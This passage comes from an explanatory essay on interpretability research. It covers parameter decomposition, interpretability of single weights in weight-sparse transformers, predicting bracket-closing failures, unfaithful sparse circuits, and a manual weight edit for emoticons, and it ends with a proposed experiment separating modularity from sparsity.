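Short descriptions of the parts are also not enough if a behaviour depends on too many of them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the paper on adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), traces how a 67-million-parameter model closes the angle bracket in "<u, v". The resulting graph explains a single token and has 158 subcomponents, which form 12,403 possible pairs.

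The team could describe most of these parts, but couldn't make sense of one in the second attention layer. Some respond to opening brackets, others to text between delimiters or to web page markup. The descriptions were useful for explaining this particular prediction. Removing the two subcomponents that contributed most to the answer lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.046, and the model shifted towards other closing marks such as ")". These two seem mainly to determine which kind of bracket to close.

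A much smaller graph of 14 subcomponents also gives the right answer when all the others are off. But it fails completely when an adversarial search is allowed to switch some of them back on, so it leaves out much of the computation. A person can keep this graph in mind, but it doesn't match what the model does as closely as the larger one.

### When does a single weight matter?

One response is to describe smaller parts, the smallest of which is a single weight. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (July 2026) tried to describe single weights in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They looked for descriptions that hold for all the text a model was trained on, because a weight may do one thing in a particular task and something else in other text.

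The researchers set each weight to zero, one at a time, and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. They then gave a language model these places in the text, with eight tokens of context on either side, and it wrote 100 short Python functions to predict when the weight matters. One successful function predicted that the weight matters when the current token is "import" or "from".

To score a guess, let L be the original loss and Δ the increase in loss when the weight is zero everywhere. The researchers switch the weight back on only where the guess applies, and call the new loss L_f. Then

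recovery = 1 − (L_f − L)/Δ.

The inverse is the recovery when the weight is turned on only at positions where the guess does not apply. The score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse. A weight counts as interpretable if its best guess scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all positions.

For example, suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If switching it back on where the guess applies leaves 0.0001 of this increase, the recovery is 0.9. If switching it on everywhere else leaves 0.0008 of it, the inverse is 0.2. The score is then 0.8, which passes. A guess that picked half of all positions at random would score about 0.5.

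Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim then tested the best guess on text that the language model had not seen. In the strictest version, the average score over ten new samples of text had to be reliably high. The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed.

| Network | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
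| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The study's workshop abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones. These higher rates match the column for one new sample.

The most informative comparison is between the two story models (9.6% and 1.5%), because they have the same architecture. The order of the four networks stayed the same whichever of four language models wrote the guesses, but the rates differed by up to about 30 percentage points. Stronger language models found more descriptions, so whether a weight counts as interpretable depends partly on which language model describes it.

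Sparsity explains the gap better than modularity does, because the study never divided the weights into groups or tested whether any groups were separable. When 98% of the weights are zero, each remaining weight must do more of the computation. About a quarter of the sparse models' high-impact weights passed the strictest test, while the dense models had hardly any high-impact weights to describe. The story models were also matched in architecture but not in ability, and Barez and colleagues note that greater weight sparsity lowers performance.

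Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that zero weights need no explanation, so the great majority of parameters in a sparse model are interpretable. This is a generous way to count. If 99% of the weights are zero and 15% of the rest have descriptions, then 99.15% of all weights are explained, but 85% of the nonzero weights still have no description.

The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Most describe simple tests for particular tokens. One neuron in the sparse story model seems to detect verbs of speech, such as "said" and "whispered". Its 20 strongest input weights appear to have five different roles. Six raise its activity at verbs of speech, three lower it at verbs such as "thought", seven respond to punctuation, and the rest respond to other specific words. These roles are more informative than one label for the neuron, but a reader would still have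 to work out how the 20 weights add up, and the neuron has 66 weaker input weights.

The result also depends on what a description may refer to. For one weight involved in closing strings, the best description based on the current token alone scored −0.98. Allowing descriptions to also use up to eight previous tokens raised the score to 0.83. The study's Python functions can't easily express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person", so some of the weights that failed may have simple descriptions in ordinary language.

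### Labels for pieces of the weights

The VPD team compared VPD's subcomponents with transcoder features from the same model. They used the same kind of odd-one-out test as Cao and colleagues, in which a language model has to pick out the one text that doesn't activate a given part.

The subcomponents scored much better when the team ignored importances below 0.1. Ignoring these seems reasonable, because it raised the model's loss only from 2.94 to 2.95. With this cutoff, the subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained to match each layer's activations, and better than transcoders trained on the model's final output.

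VPD trains its parts to be removable in any combination, but transcoders don't. If separability made parts much easier to read, VPD should have beaten both kinds of transcoder. The result suggests that parts can respond to a coherent set of texts whether or not they are separable in this sense.

The test is also fairly easy to pass, since the judge only needs to notice that the texts have something in common. The team's automated labels sometimes missed the main pattern. For example, two query subcomponents tend to respond just after the first token of a text, whatever the words are, but their labels did not mention this.

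Parts in constant use are harder to understand. The query subcomponent behind attention to recent tokens matters at almost every position, so saying when it matters explains little, and one has to know what it does. A description only of when it matters would be too broad to pass in the single-weight study. Such parts may also be hard to isolate. A comment on the forum post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* suggests that VPD would have trouble separating several circuits in one layer if they were all active at every position.

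### Predicting failures on long lists

A description is more convincing if it lets people predict behaviour they haven't seen. Gao and colleagues did this with the circuit that decides whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. They interpreted this circuit and two others by hand, spending about a day on each, and had deliberately chosen tasks that looked simple.

The model first marks every opening bracket. An attention head then spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far, so its output is the average of these marks. The model uses this average as a measure of how deeply the list is nested. A later head raises the probability of two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold.

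An average is an unreliable way to count because it also depends on the length of the text. Suppose the threshold is 0.15 and a nested list opens with two brackets. After ten tokens the average is 0.2, and the model correctly closes both. After 40 tokens the average is only 0.05, so the model should close just one. A flat list should cause the opposite error if it follows a comment with unmatched brackets. If three of the comment's five tokens and one of the list's ten tokens are brackets, the average is 4/15, or about 0.27, which is above the threshold.

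Both kinds of error occurred. On long nested lists, the whole model, not just the extracted circuit, closed too few brackets. This error varied with the value of the channel that carries the average. A misleading code comment also made the model close a flat list with two brackets.

Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. They may use a similar average, but someone might have guessed that small models do worse on long lists without seeing the circuit. Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models do badly on largely the same tokens. This could mean they work in similar ways, or just that some tokens are hard to predict. The effect of the comment and the link to a single channel are more specific evidence, but they come from the sparse model.

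This success came from sparse weights, which made the steps visible, and a simple task, which kept them few. Separability doesn't explain it, because the bracket circuit has many connections to the rest of the network and nobody divided the dense models into parts.

Nothing in the attention queries that the VPD team had found for "<u, v" depended on the comma, which suggested that the model might also predict a closing bracket straight after "u". The team checked this smaller prediction and found that ">" was the most likely next token there, with a probability of 0.119.

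### A readable circuit can predict the wrong thing

Jacob Drori's replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, includes a prediction that would have failed. The task was to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with the pronoun that matches the first name. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two names had opposite genders. A model can get these sentences right by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender.

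On those sentences, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it can't have relied on the second rule alone. Of 100 searches, 77 found a circuit that reached the target loss. Many of these circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability when the genders matched. Someone who understood such a circuit perfectly would have predicted the opposite of what the full model usually does in those cases.

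The search could even find circuits for behaviour that the model had never learned. About 30 nodes were enough to produce "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one with over 95% accuracy, compared with about ten nodes for the real pronoun task.

Drori blames the search method rather than sparse training. He set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues froze them at their average activations. He suspects that using averages would have given more faithful circuits, but those circuits would have needed around 100 nodes for simple pronoun matching. As in the angle-bracket example, the more readable account may be less accurate.

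### Rewriting emoticons by hand

People who understand a part should also be able to change it deliberately. The VPD team tried to make its model turn every emoticon, such as ":)", into the surprised face ":o". Always putting "o" after a colon would not work, because colons have many other uses.

The team found six subcomponents in one weight matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon but little, if at all, to the same character elsewhere. It edited one of them. A subcomponent uvᵀ reads along v and writes along u, so the team kept v and replaced u:

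W′ = W − uvᵀ − αôvᵀ.

Here ô is the unit direction that raises the probability of "o", and α sets the strength of the edit. The formula has a minus sign before α because v·x is negative when this subcomponent responds to an emoticon. If v·x is −2 and α is 3, the edited piece adds 6ô to the activations.

The edit worked as intended, with some side effects. The team compared it with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small low-rank addition to a weight matrix. When trained on ten examples, LoRA disturbed the text near emoticons less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it did better than the manual edit on both measures.

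Separability helped because the edit depended on finding a part that responds to emoticons and little else. But the VPD team calls the example cherry-picked, because they chose emoticons after noticing that the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to them. The edit also required little understanding of the model. The researchers had to know when the part was active and which direction stood for "o", but not how the model recognizes an emoticon.

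The comparison doesn't show that training makes the decomposition unnecessary, either. The team took LoRA's training examples from places where the chosen subcomponent mattered, so LoRA also benefited from the decomposition. Without the decomposition, someone would have had to find and label the emoticons another way.

### What a fair comparison would need

None of these tests compares a modular network with an equally capable ordinary one. Korznikov and colleagues come closest. They compared a sparse network with a dense one matched for ability and found that the sparse network's neurons were easier to describe.

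They also traced how the sparse network completes "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". Eleven neurons were enough to keep 95% of the probability of "eat". When they set a neuron for hunger to a strongly negative value, "eat" became much less likely, while unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely. For 14 of 15 other prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons was enough. But the sparse and dense networks differ in how many neurons are active, not in whether the neurons form modules.

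To separate the effects of modularity and sparsity, researchers could train four networks on the same data to the same loss: one modular and sparse, one modular and dense, one sparse but not modular, and one that is neither. They would then pick behaviours at random, so that nobody could select the easy ones.

People or AI systems would study each network's parts for a fixed time, then predict its answers to new kinds of input, such as unusually long lists, and the effects of removing particular parts. A control group would spend the same time studying only example inputs and outputs, because knowing the task is sometimes enough to guess the answer. If the control group were right 70% of the time for both networks, and those who studied the parts were right 85% of the time for the modular network and 75% for the ordinary one, studying the parts would have improved accuracy by 15 points and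 5 points respectively. If people are supposed to oversee such systems, some of the predictors should be people, since an AI system may follow descriptions that a person can't.

Because weight-sparse models take so much compute to train, an experiment with all four networks would have to be small for now. Among larger models, Wang and colleagues' two mixtures of experts are already nearly matched, but the experts specialize in topics in one model and in parts of speech in the other. Researchers could show people which experts process which texts, then ask them to predict which abilities will suffer when a few experts are switched off. Because both models use the same number of parameters for each token, sparsity could not explain a difference in how well people predict the effects in each model.
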